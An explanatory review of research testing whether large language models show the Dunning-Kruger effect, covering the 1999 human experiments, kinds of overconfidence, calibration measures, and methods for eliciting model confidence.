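# Testing whether language models show the Dunning-Kruger effect, within one model and between models

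## What the Dunning-Kruger effect is and why it is tested on language models

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the reported tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate themselves the most. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999, after experiments in which students took a test and then guessed how well they had done. Since 2023, several research groups have looked for the same pattern in large language models. A model can answer an exam question and state how sure it is of the answer, so researchers can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy, much as Kruger and Dunning compared students' guesses with their scores.

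The practical reason to test language models for the effect is that people often rely on answers they cannot check. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) name healthcare, legal reasoning and scientific research as fields where a confident wrong answer is risky. They point out that a model showing the effect would state high confidence just where it is most likely to be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) add the case of software that acts on its own and has to recognise when it is too unsure to go ahead.

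There is also a scientific reason to test models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper on programming questions, examines whether models share a human pattern of overconfidence. Some explanations of the human pattern are that people start with overly positive beliefs about themselves or have no incentive to judge themselves accurately. The paper argues that these explanations do not apply directly to models. If models also show the pattern, it must have a different cause in them.

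### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, ran four studies on undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them on how closely their ratings tracked those of seven professional comedians (they dropped an eighth, who disagreed with all the others). The second study gave 45 students 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the law-school admission test, and the third gave 84 students 20 questions on English grammar.

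In the fourth study, 140 students worked on ten logic puzzles known as Wason selection tasks. Each puzzle shows four cards and a rule, and the solver has to pick the cards that need turning over to test the rule. For example, if the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other, the correct cards are A and 4.

Students judged themselves in two ways. They gave a percentile rank, meaning the share of fellow students they thought they had beaten, and in every study but the one on humour they also guessed how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quartiles by actual score. These are the averages for the bottom quartile:

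| Test | Students | Actual percentile | Own estimate of ability (percentile) | Own estimate of test rank (percentile) | Believed correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 16 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked | no right answers to count |
| Logic, 20 questions | 11 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 17 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Card puzzles, 10 questions | 37 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

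People's estimates of their rank and of their score go wrong in different ways. In the first logic study, students on average placed themselves at the 61st percentile on the test, although the true average must be the 50th. Their average guess at their number of correct answers was much closer, at 13.3 against an actual 12.9, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The bottom quartile guessed nearly five too many, and the top quartile guessed 14.0 but got 16.9. Top students also ranked themselves too low in all four studies. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had misjudged how well other people did. After seeing five classmates' tests, the best grammar students raised their estimate of their rank but did not change their estimate of their score.

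They proposed a different explanation, called a dual burden, for the bottom quartile. The skill needed to do a task is often the same skill needed to judge the result. Someone who does not know a grammar rule will break it and, for the same reason, miss the mistake on rereading. People generally choose the answer that looks best to them, so a person who cannot see the error still assumes the answer was right. Psychologists call the missing ability metacognition, which here means knowing when one is likely to be correct and when not.

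When the grammar students graded those five classmates' tests, the bottom quartile's grades correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, and the top quartile's at 0.66. In the card-puzzle study, a random half of the students read a short training packet on solving such puzzles before reviewing their own answers. In the bottom quartile, trained students correctly marked 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, and untrained students 3.5. These trained students lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

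The training result is the paper's strongest evidence for the dual burden. It shows that gaining the skill is enough to lower people's estimates of their own performance, which is slightly weaker than showing that lacking the skill had raised those estimates. Critics have since argued that arithmetic alone produces much of the quartile pattern, an objection Kruger and Dunning had already raised themselves.

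Kruger and Dunning also limited the claim with two conditions. First, they expected the effect where knowing about a subject more or less amounts to being good at it, as with grammar or logic. Basketball is different, because a coach may understand the game perfectly and know very well that he cannot dunk. Second, a person needs enough knowledge to produce an answer that seems plausible. Most people realise that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs. Factual and programming questions clearly meet the first condition. The second rules out fewer questions for a language model than for a person, because a model will usually produce something plausible whatever the question.

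In popular use the effect has become the claim that stupid people are too stupid to know it. Kruger and Dunning claimed nothing of the kind. By "incompetent" they meant less competent than one's peers at a particular task, which is a matter of degree, and they made no claim about how the same people would do at anything else. Nor did their weakest students generally think themselves better than the strongest. The bottom quartile in grammar put its test rank at the 61st percentile and the top quartile put its own at the 70th. (There is one small exception, in the first logic study, where the bottom quartile's guess of 14.2 correct answers edged past the top quartile's 14.0.)

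### Three kinds of overconfidence

A percentile rank and a number of correct answers are different things to be wrong about, but psychologists had long filed errors about both under "overconfidence". In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three meanings of the word:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes he got five questions out of ten right when he got three.
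- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking that one did better than others. A student guesses that she came top when half the class beat her.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

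Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. After a hard test, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. After an easy one, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this by arguing that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Their estimates therefore shift towards what they expected before the test, and their estimates of others shift more. Kruger and Dunning's percentile question measures overplacement and their number-correct question measures overestimation, so a finding on one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

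The most common method in this research is instead to ask people how sure they are of each answer. With this method, overestimation and overprecision are the same error and can't be separated. One of Moore and Healy's example questions is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Suppose someone answers "a liqueur" with 95% confidence, but is right only 70% of the time on questions where she is that sure. She has overestimated her chance of getting the item right, which also means she has been too certain of what she knows.

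Overestimation and overprecision can be separated only when they conflict, such as when someone is too sure of having done badly. A single two-option question doesn't allow this. If the question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, someone who picks the precious stone and is very sure that was wrong is simply sure that absinthe is a liqueur. On a whole test, however, a student can be 90% sure of having scored below five but actually have scored seven. Moore and Healy therefore suggest asking for an estimate over a set of questions.

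It may matter a good deal whether people rate their confidence in each answer or estimate how many they got right. In 1991, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that overconfidence disappears when people estimate the total. Kruger and Dunning replied that their students still overestimated their totals when the three studies with such data were combined. Most studies of language models collect confidence answer by answer, so the overconfidence they report is the merged quantity.

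### Asking a model how sure it is

To give a model a multiple-choice test, a script sends it the question, the lettered options, an instruction to choose one, and a request for a confidence rating. Ghosh and Panday tell the model to answer and to "rate your confidence on a scale from 0 to 100", where 0 means complete uncertainty and 100 means absolute certainty. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability for every option, so a model might put 0.7 on B and spread 0.3 over the others. They rescale the probabilities if they don't add up to 1. The script then checks the chosen letter against the answer key. The model generates its confidence rating as text, just as it generates its answer, so the rating is not a direct measurement of the model's internal state.

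A model's actual performance is the fraction of questions it answers correctly. Its perceived performance is usually its average stated confidence, put on the same scale from 0 to 1. The overconfidence gap is perceived performance minus actual performance, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

Calibration is a stricter standard than a zero gap between average confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at each level of confidence. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and if only 60% are, the model is overconfident at that level. A model with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model might state 100% confidence on half the questions and get 80% of those right, then state 50% on the other half and get 70% of those right. Its average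 confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on several question sets. The models' average confidence in their favoured answers was 88%, but 79% of answers were correct, so current models are somewhat overconfident overall. An average over all models and questions cannot show whether the Dunning-Kruger effect is present, because the effect concerns where the gap between confidence and accuracy is widest.

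### The first tests on models

The earliest attempt, *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (Singh, Devkota and colleagues, September 2023), tested nine models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Bard and PaLM 2 from Google, two Claude models from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Each model answered 40 questions: 20 on myths, misquotations and other common misconceptions, 10 on mathematics and 10 on law-school logic. Before and after each question, the model gave a score from 1 to 10 for how well it would do or had done, and another for how it compared with other models. The researchers counted scores above 7 as high confidence and scores below 5 as low, then tallied right and wrong answers in each group.

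GPT-4 gave a high confidence score to all 40 of its answers, of which 25 were right and 15 wrong. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model was highly confident before answering 23 questions that it then got wrong. Claude-2's scores varied widely, and on the logic questions it rated itself close to zero, below the bottom of the scale it had been given. Singh and colleagues concluded that the results had "intriguing parallels" with the Dunning-Kruger effect but were not solid evidence of it. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Show Human-like Biases?* (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

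A rough check using the published counts gives mixed evidence for the effect. The check treats a score of 9 out of 10 as 90% confidence, which is crude. GPT-4's average score after answering was 8.9 and its accuracy was 63%, a gap of about 27 percentage points. The 13-billion LLaMA model averaged 7.7 and got at most 13 of the 40 questions right, so its gap was at least 44 points. The weaker model was more overconfident, as the effect would predict. But Claude-2 averaged 5.4 and got between 14 and 22 questions right, so its gap was between about zero and 19 points. It was less overconfident than GPT-4 despite being less accurate, which does not fit the predicted pattern.

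The study has other weaknesses. Models that did not respond well to the standard prompt received a longer one, so differences between models may partly be differences between prompts. The researchers also sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and found that confidence mostly fell as difficulty rose. They compared the high confidence on easy questions to the way unskilled people overestimate themselves. But high confidence is a fault only if the answers are wrong, and the researchers did not report accuracy for each level, only confidence. For the questions on misconceptions, the levels were really topics, with nutrition at level 2 and the paranormal at level 3, and neither is obviously harder.

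The study's main omission was a measure of how the overconfidence gap changes as accuracy falls. Two years later, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* gave two formal definitions, one for a single model across domains where it scores better or worse, and one for comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

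## Two versions of the question: one model across domains, or many models compared

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* took its two definitions from psychology, where the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" covers several related findings.

In the intra-participant version, the question is whether a single participant overestimates itself more in the domains where it scores lower. A domain is a group of questions on one subject, such as one programming language. For a model M and a domain D, the overconfidence gap is

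Gap(M, D) = PP(M, D) − AP(M, D)

where PP is perceived performance and AP is actual performance, both taken on that domain's questions alone. A researcher keeps the model fixed, works out the gap for every domain, and checks whether the gap grows as AP falls. Suppose a model is 95% confident and 93% accurate on Python, but 85% confident and 50% accurate on COBOL, an old business language. Its confidence has dropped by 10 points and its accuracy by 43, so the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.35. The model is less sure of itself on COBOL and still shows the effect.

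In the inter-participant version, the question is whether participants with lower scores overestimate themselves more. Each model now gets a single gap, averaged over all the domains:

Gap(M) = mean of PP(M, D) over all domains − mean of AP(M, D) over all domains

The researcher then checks whether this figure grows as mean AP falls from one model to the next. In both versions a common summary is the correlation between the gap and AP, and the effect predicts a negative one. (AP is also part of the gap, so arithmetic alone can produce some negative correlation.)

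A hospital that has already chosen a model needs the intra-participant answer to know which kinds of question to double-check. A company thinking of replacing an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one needs the inter-participant answer to know whether the cheaper model's confidence will also be less trustworthy.

### Neither version implies the other

Four invented models, with results on the same three domains, show that either version can hold without the other.

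| Model | Accuracy by domain | Confidence by domain | Gap by domain | Mean accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| X | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.02, 0.15, 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Y | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

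W and X each have almost no gap in their best domain and a gap of about 0.3 in their worst, so the intra-participant version holds for both. The inter-participant version fails because X is 20 points more accurate than W on average but exactly as overconfident. For Y and Z, only the inter-participant version holds. Y, the weaker model, is overconfident by 10 points in every domain, while Z is never overconfident, and neither model's gap changes from domain to domain.

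Calculating a single correlation across every combination of model and domain can make a difference between models look like a pattern within each model. For the six points that belong to Y and Z, the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −0.46, even though neither model is more overconfident in its weak domains. The correlation is negative because the lowest-accuracy points belong to Y, which is overconfident in every domain.

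The choice of domains can also decide the inter-participant result. W and X tie only because each domain counts equally. If the easiest domain made up 80% of the test and the others 10% each, X would be more overconfident, with a gap of 0.059 against 0.045. If the hardest domain made up 80%, W would be more overconfident, with a gap of 0.255 against 0.241. These differences are small, but the weighting alone reverses the order, so a study that reports one mean gap per model needs to explain how it weighted the domains.

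Similarly, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) write in *Individual differences in overconfidence* that it is unclear whether people's overconfidence is mainly specific to particular domains or a fairly stable trait that some people have more of. A mean gap describes a participant well only if overconfidence is something like a trait. Otherwise, it reflects both the participant and the particular exam.

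### The human studies cited for each version

The code-model paper cites two studies from 2018 for the intra-participant version, and neither gives it much support.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, gave 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada two tests. One had 30 mathematics problems from practice papers for a graduate-school admission exam. In the other, students named the emotion in each of 72 photographs of people's eyes. Before and after each test, students spread ten coins or tokens over ten boxes, one for each tenth of the participants at their university, ranked from lowest to highest. Students with real coins could keep whatever they had put in the correct box. The researchers measured overplacement as the average position of the coins or tokens minus the student's true rank.

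The results differ between the two domains, at least for some groups. Before the tests, and without payment for accuracy, European Canadians placed themselves about 10 percentile points too high on the emotion test and 3 points too high on mathematics. Hong Kong students were about 6 points too high on each. But these are averages over people, and the researchers chose the tests because they expected students to know their own mathematical ability better, which is different from being better at mathematics. The comparison involves almost no difference in performance, because a score here is a rank among fellow students, so a whole sample averages roughly the 50th percentile on both tests. Testing the intra-participant version would mean checking whether each student was more overconfident on the test they did worse on, which was not the researchers' question.

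*Overconfidence Across Cultures* (Moore, Dev and Goncharova, 2018) compared participants from the United States, Britain, India and China, and found that task difficulty affected overestimation and overplacement in the same way across cultures. So overconfidence changes with task difficulty, which is part of what the intra-participant version requires, but the study doesn't show that the change follows an individual's own strengths and weaknesses.

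A better human example comes from medicine. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure. In one of these, by Fox and colleagues in 2000, 22 newly qualified British doctors rated their own clinical skills, and an observer scored them on practical tasks at a series of stations. They judged themselves less accurately at the stations where they did badly. The study at least compares better and worse performances by the same people, but it is very small, and Davis and colleagues don't say whether the doctors rated themselves too high or too low.

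The inter-participant version has much firmer support. The code-model paper cites four studies for it, and *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) counts all four as conceptual replications of Kruger and Dunning's result. The participants were undergraduates taking a class exam, novice physicians judging how well they interviewed patients (Hodges, Regehr and Martin, 2001), medical students on a hospital placement, and medical laboratory technicians. These studies compare stronger and weaker performers on the same task, as the inter-participant version requires. In another example, from the review by Davis and colleagues, 311 trainee family doctors predicted their exam marks, and the lowest-scoring quarter predicted theirs poorly.

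The human studies compare people on a single task, but the inter-participant formula averages each model over many domains before comparing it with the others. Kruger and Dunning made no claim about people who are weak in general, so the closest counterpart to their result would compare the models within each domain. For example, it would test whether the models that score worst on the Prolog questions are also the most overconfident on them. The average alone can't show whether a pattern holds in every domain or comes from only a few.

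### Is the intra-participant version just the hard-easy effect?

The hard-easy effect is the finding that people are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Moore and Healy found the same pattern in people's estimates of their scores on whole tests.

As the formula stands, the intra-participant version is the hard-easy effect (greater overconfidence on harder questions), measured on domains instead of single questions. One way to judge how hard a set of questions is for a model is to count how many it gets wrong. If a model scores 50% on COBOL and 93% on Python, COBOL is the harder domain for it, and "more overconfident where it scores worse" means the same as "more overconfident where the questions are harder". The code-model paper lists the hard-easy effect as a separate bias for future work, but its introduction treats the rarer programming languages as the harder tasks.

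The effect of a model's own weakness in a domain can be distinguished from the effect of the domain's difficulty only if difficulty is measured independently of that model, for instance by how well other models do. If one model scores 80% on Prolog and 40% on Fortran, and another scores 40% on Prolog and 80% on Fortran, the two languages are equally hard on average. If each model is more overconfident in the language it is worse at, overconfidence follows the model's own weakness. If both are more overconfident on Fortran, something about the Fortran questions is responsible. With many models and domains, a researcher can test this statistically by checking whether a model is unusually overconfident where its score is unusually low for that domain.

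It is unclear whether the intra-participant version tests what Kruger and Dunning claimed about people. They observed a difference between people who took the same test, and the intra-participant version doesn't compare participants. But their explanation also has a consequence for individuals. If answering a question takes the same skill as judging the answer, someone who knows logic but not grammar should misjudge her grammar but not her logic. A model with a larger gap in its weak domains fits that prediction.

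A larger gap between confidence and accuracy in a model's weak domains also fits other explanations. Moore and Healy argue that people with imperfect information fall back towards what they expected before the test, which predicts a larger gap on hard material for skilled and unskilled people alike. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to favour Kruger and Dunning's explanation. A researcher would need evidence that the model is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in its weak domains.

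The intra-participant version has the advantage of cancelling out any confidence habit that applies equally across a model's domains. Such habits can distort a comparison between models, because developers train their models differently, and one model may state 95% confidence where another would state 80% for the same chance of being right. The disadvantage is that each domain has different questions, so a badly written set of COBOL questions affects only one of the domains being compared. In a comparison between models, every model answers the same questions, so the bad set affects them all.

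### Three ways to measure the error

The gap in both formulas is signed, so it shows the direction of the error. It is also the standard measure in human studies. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a procedure in which people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certainty). The researcher then subtracts mean accuracy from mean confidence.

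Using each participant's own score in the subtraction can change the result. Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated a cruder measure, which compares a group's average self-placement with the 50th percentile. Among students paid for accuracy, the Japanese looked the least overconfident of the four groups on this measure after the emotion test. When the researchers instead subtracted each student's actual rank, the Japanese became the most overconfident, because they had done worse on the test. Likewise, a model's high stated confidence is no evidence of overconfidence until someone has checked its answers.

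Machine-learning researchers often report a different quantity, expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. In each bin they take the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, ignore its sign, and average the results, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |PP_b − AP_b|

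Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and PP_b and AP_b are the mean confidence and the accuracy within the bin. Without the absolute-value bars, the sum would be the signed gap. ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of the gap, and it is larger whenever the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. A model that is 20 points overconfident in one bin and 20 points underconfident in another, with half its answers in each, has a gap of zero and an ECE of 0.20.

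ECE is the better measure of how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted, but it can't test for the Dunning-Kruger effect because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in its best domain, but in its worst domain it gets 50% of answers right while stating 30% confidence. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 as its accuracy falls. On a chart this would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the model is underconfident in its weak domain and the effect predicts overconfidence there.

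Chance also inflates ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will differ slightly from its stated confidence on any finite set of questions, and every difference adds to ECE. With 50 questions and all the answers in a single bin, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is about 0.025 if it is right 95% of the time and about 0.056 if it is right 50% of the time. So ECE tends to rise as accuracy falls towards 50%, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. In the signed gap, chance differences in opposite directions cancel out on average.

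The third measure is percentile self-placement, which Kruger and Dunning used for their best-known results. It is hard to use with models because it needs a reference population. Muthukrishna and colleagues told students exactly whom they were competing with, and didn't let them continue until they could answer a question about it. If a researcher asks a model what percentage of other models it would beat, it is unclear which models count. The true answer also changes whenever a developer releases a new model, possibly after the tested model's training has ended. A study of six models also has only six possible ranks.

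Percentile placement and the signed gap can also give opposite results, because overestimation and overplacement respond to difficulty in opposite ways. The intra-participant version compares hard domains with easy ones, so percentile placement could show less overconfidence in the same domains where the signed gap shows more. This is less of a problem within one domain, where people who overestimate their scores usually overplace themselves too, as *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains. The inter-participant version can therefore use either measure as long as it stays within one domain.

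Difficulty also affects which people seem worst at judging their own performance. Ehrlinger and colleagues describe 2006 experiments by Burson, Larrick and Klayman in which participants of all skill levels thought they had beaten most of their peers on an easy task and lost to most of them on a hard one. Low performers therefore looked badly overconfident on the easy task but quite accurate on the hard one, where top performers made larger errors. Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that Kruger and Dunning's tests were not easy, with average scores as low as 49%, and that poor performers still overrated themselves.

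They also pooled the existing data to find which mistake was responsible, and concluded that poor performers misjudged their own results, not their peers'. If that is right, researchers lose little by leaving percentiles out when they test models, because the signed gap measures the part of the error that the Dunning-Kruger explanation addresses.

### What counts as a participant

In a study of people, each person is a participant, but a study of language models can define a participant in several ways. The code-model study tried four: different models, one model playing different personas, repeated samples from one model, and different wordings of the prompt. It added the last three because there were few models to compare, and because treating each model as one participant ignores how much its answers vary. Researchers can generate as many participants as they want in these three ways,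 but the participants belong to different populations, and a result for one population is little evidence about another.

Different models are the closest match to different people. They differ in training and knowledge, so a result can support a claim about weaker and stronger models. The population is still rather vague. It might be all models, the popular ones, or those that were easy to access at the time of the study.

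**Personas** are instructions to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a first-year student or a senior engineer. A model that plays a beginner hasn't lost any knowledge. Its answers may get worse and its stated confidence may drop, but both changes reflect how the model portrays beginners. If its training text contains many examples of overconfident beginners, the model might reproduce the Dunning-Kruger pattern as part of the role, but that would be a finding about how the model represents people.

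**Repeated samples** come from running one model on the same questions several times, with a setting called temperature raised to make its word choice more random. The population is all the answer sheets that the model might produce. Like a student retaking the same exam, the model scores higher on some attempts without being more skilled on them, and these chance differences in score can create a false Dunning-Kruger pattern.

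**Prompt wordings** are paraphrases of the same request, and the code-model study used ten. They can change performance because a model may misunderstand a clumsy instruction. The population is the set of ways a user might phrase the question. Comparing wordings could show whether those that lower accuracy leave confidence unchanged, but a wording that lowers accuracy does not make the model itself less capable.

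Only a comparison of different models can answer the inter-participant question in the sense that matters to the company choosing a cheaper model. The other designs are better seen as checks on how stable one model's result is. If a model's gap on COBOL is 0.35 under one wording and 0.05 under another, neither figure should count as the model's gap.

### How much a handful of models can show

A comparison of six models has only six data points, so an ordinary (Pearson) correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of −0.70 would look strong, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to +0.26, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect, absent or mildly reversed. Significance is no easier to reach with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. The six models must fall in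 the predicted order, with at most two separate swaps between neighbours.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent, which they usually aren't. Models from one developer often share training data, design and the later training that shapes how they express confidence. Of the six models in the code-model study, two come from OpenAI and two from Microsoft's Phi series. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can create the same dependence between models from different companies. If a family of models tends to state 95% confidence, testing four of its members mostly measures that one tendency four times.

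A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If n models fall into families of m members each, and the gaps of two models in the same family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average gap the n models are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Twelve models in three families of four, with ρ at 0.8, are worth about three and a half. The loss is harder to calculate for a correlation between gap and accuracy, because it depends on whether accuracy varies mainly within families or between them.

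Developers often release the same design in several sizes, and the larger models usually score higher. Comparing sizes within such a family keeps much of the training the same, so a larger gap in the smaller model is less likely to come from differences in how two companies train their models to express confidence. It is therefore better to test for the pattern within each of many families and count how many show it.

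For the intra-participant version, the sample size is the number of domains. The code-model study used 37 programming languages, which is enough to detect a moderate correlation within one model, although some of the languages, such as C and C++, are closely related. A result from one model applies only to that model, and showing that others behave the same way requires testing more models. Six models tested on 37 languages produce 222 gaps, but these are not independent observations, and the sample size for a claim about weaker and stronger models is still six.

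## Getting a confidence figure out of a model

Researchers score a model's actual performance against an answer key, but their measure of its perceived performance depends on how they ask for it. They use six main methods, which can give very different gaps between perceived and actual performance for the same model on the same questions.

| Method | What it measures | Can it test the intra-participant version? | Can it test the inter-participant version? |
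|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability with each answer | The chance of being right that the model writes next to its answer | Yes | Yes, if every model gets the same prompt and scale |
| Forecast before answering | The success the model predicts from the question alone | Yes | Yes, if no model can work out the answer first |
| Estimate of the total afterwards | The score the model believes it got on a whole test | Yes, with separate tests for each domain | Yes |
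| Probability of the chosen option | How strongly the model favours one option as it answers | Yes | Only for models that expose these probabilities |
| Agreement across repeated samples | How often the model gives the same answer again | Yes, with many samples | Yes, with many samples and the same settings |
| Pairwise comparison of questions | Which questions the model is more confident about | Only whether it ranks its weak domains low | No |

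### A stated probability with each answer

Asking for a number next to each answer takes little effort and works with any chatbot. It also gives an absolute confidence, which a researcher can compare directly with accuracy. The main problem is that models use very few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and it got 85% of those questions right.

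If a model states 95% confidence on every question, its overconfidence gap is 0.95 minus its accuracy, so the gap must widen wherever accuracy falls. This affects tests for the effect both within one model and between models.

The choice of scale also changes the result. When Dai and Wang offered a scale from 60 to 100, the models' replies still clustered near the top. Researchers usually convert such replies to a 0–1 range, so a reply of 90 counts as 0.90 on a 0–100 scale but as (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 on a 60–100 scale. A model that writes 90 on both would look 15 points less overconfident on the second. For every model Dai and Wang tried, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale.

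Larger changes to the question can make confidence figures even less reliable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 27% of those cases. Under that scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never have passed.

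*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Stated confidence was fairly stable when only the scale or a few words of the prompt changed, but less stable when models had to choose among verbal expressions. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble than larger ones. This is a problem for the inter-participant version, because small models are usually the weak performers, so the gaps between their confidence and performance are the least reliable in the comparison.

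Researchers can also ask for confidence in a separate step. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Converting these classes to their midpoints caps confidence at 0.95, so a model that is always right and always "almost certain" would look underconfident by five percentage points.

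### Forecasts and estimates of a total score

A forecast is a confidence figure that the model gives before it tries to answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, as the inter-participant version of the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

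Models that reason at length before replying can solve the whole task in their hidden reasoning and then "forecast" a result they already have. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for these tasks.

*Blind Spots* (2026) collected models' forecasts of their own success on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, forecasts exceeded success rates by 13 points for the large model GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points, because the models lowered their forecasts by slightly less than their success rates fell.

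Forecasts are useful for deciding whether to give a model a task. They test Kruger and Dunning's explanation less directly, because it concerns people who look at their own wrong answer and fail to see the mistake. Asking a model after the test to estimate its total score is much closer to what the students in their study did.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) collected such totals for predictions of American football results. Each week, about 50 people and two chatbots picked the winners of the coming games and then estimated how many they had picked correctly. On average, ChatGPT estimated 67.1% and scored 66.4%, while Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and scored 56.7%.

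Despite its near-perfect average, ChatGPT misjudged its score by about nine points in a typical week. It gave roughly the same estimate every week, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, while its actual scores had a standard deviation of 12.5. Asking for totals also yields little data, since nine weeks of games produced only nine estimates from ChatGPT.

### Asking before the answer can shrink the effect

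Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on the same material in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The expert questions came from GPQA and were written by people who had a doctorate or were working towards one.

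In answer-free confidence estimation, the paper's own method, the model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then asks for the answers. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, calculated from the paper's results for each subject.

| Model | MMLU: stated with each answer | MMLU: total afterwards | MMLU: forecast | GPQA: stated with each answer | GPQA: total afterwards | GPQA: forecast |
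|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 17.7 | 13.4 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.2 | 32.9 | 12.6 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |

Over all nine subjects, the forecast cut GPT-4o's error from 23.2 to 13.2 points, a fall of 43%. The paper reports a 58% fall for GPT-4o, but its summary column swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, and the 58% is Claude's. But on college biology, where Claude got close to 90% right, the forecast raised Claude's error from 4.2 to 17.1 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make models underconfident on easy material.

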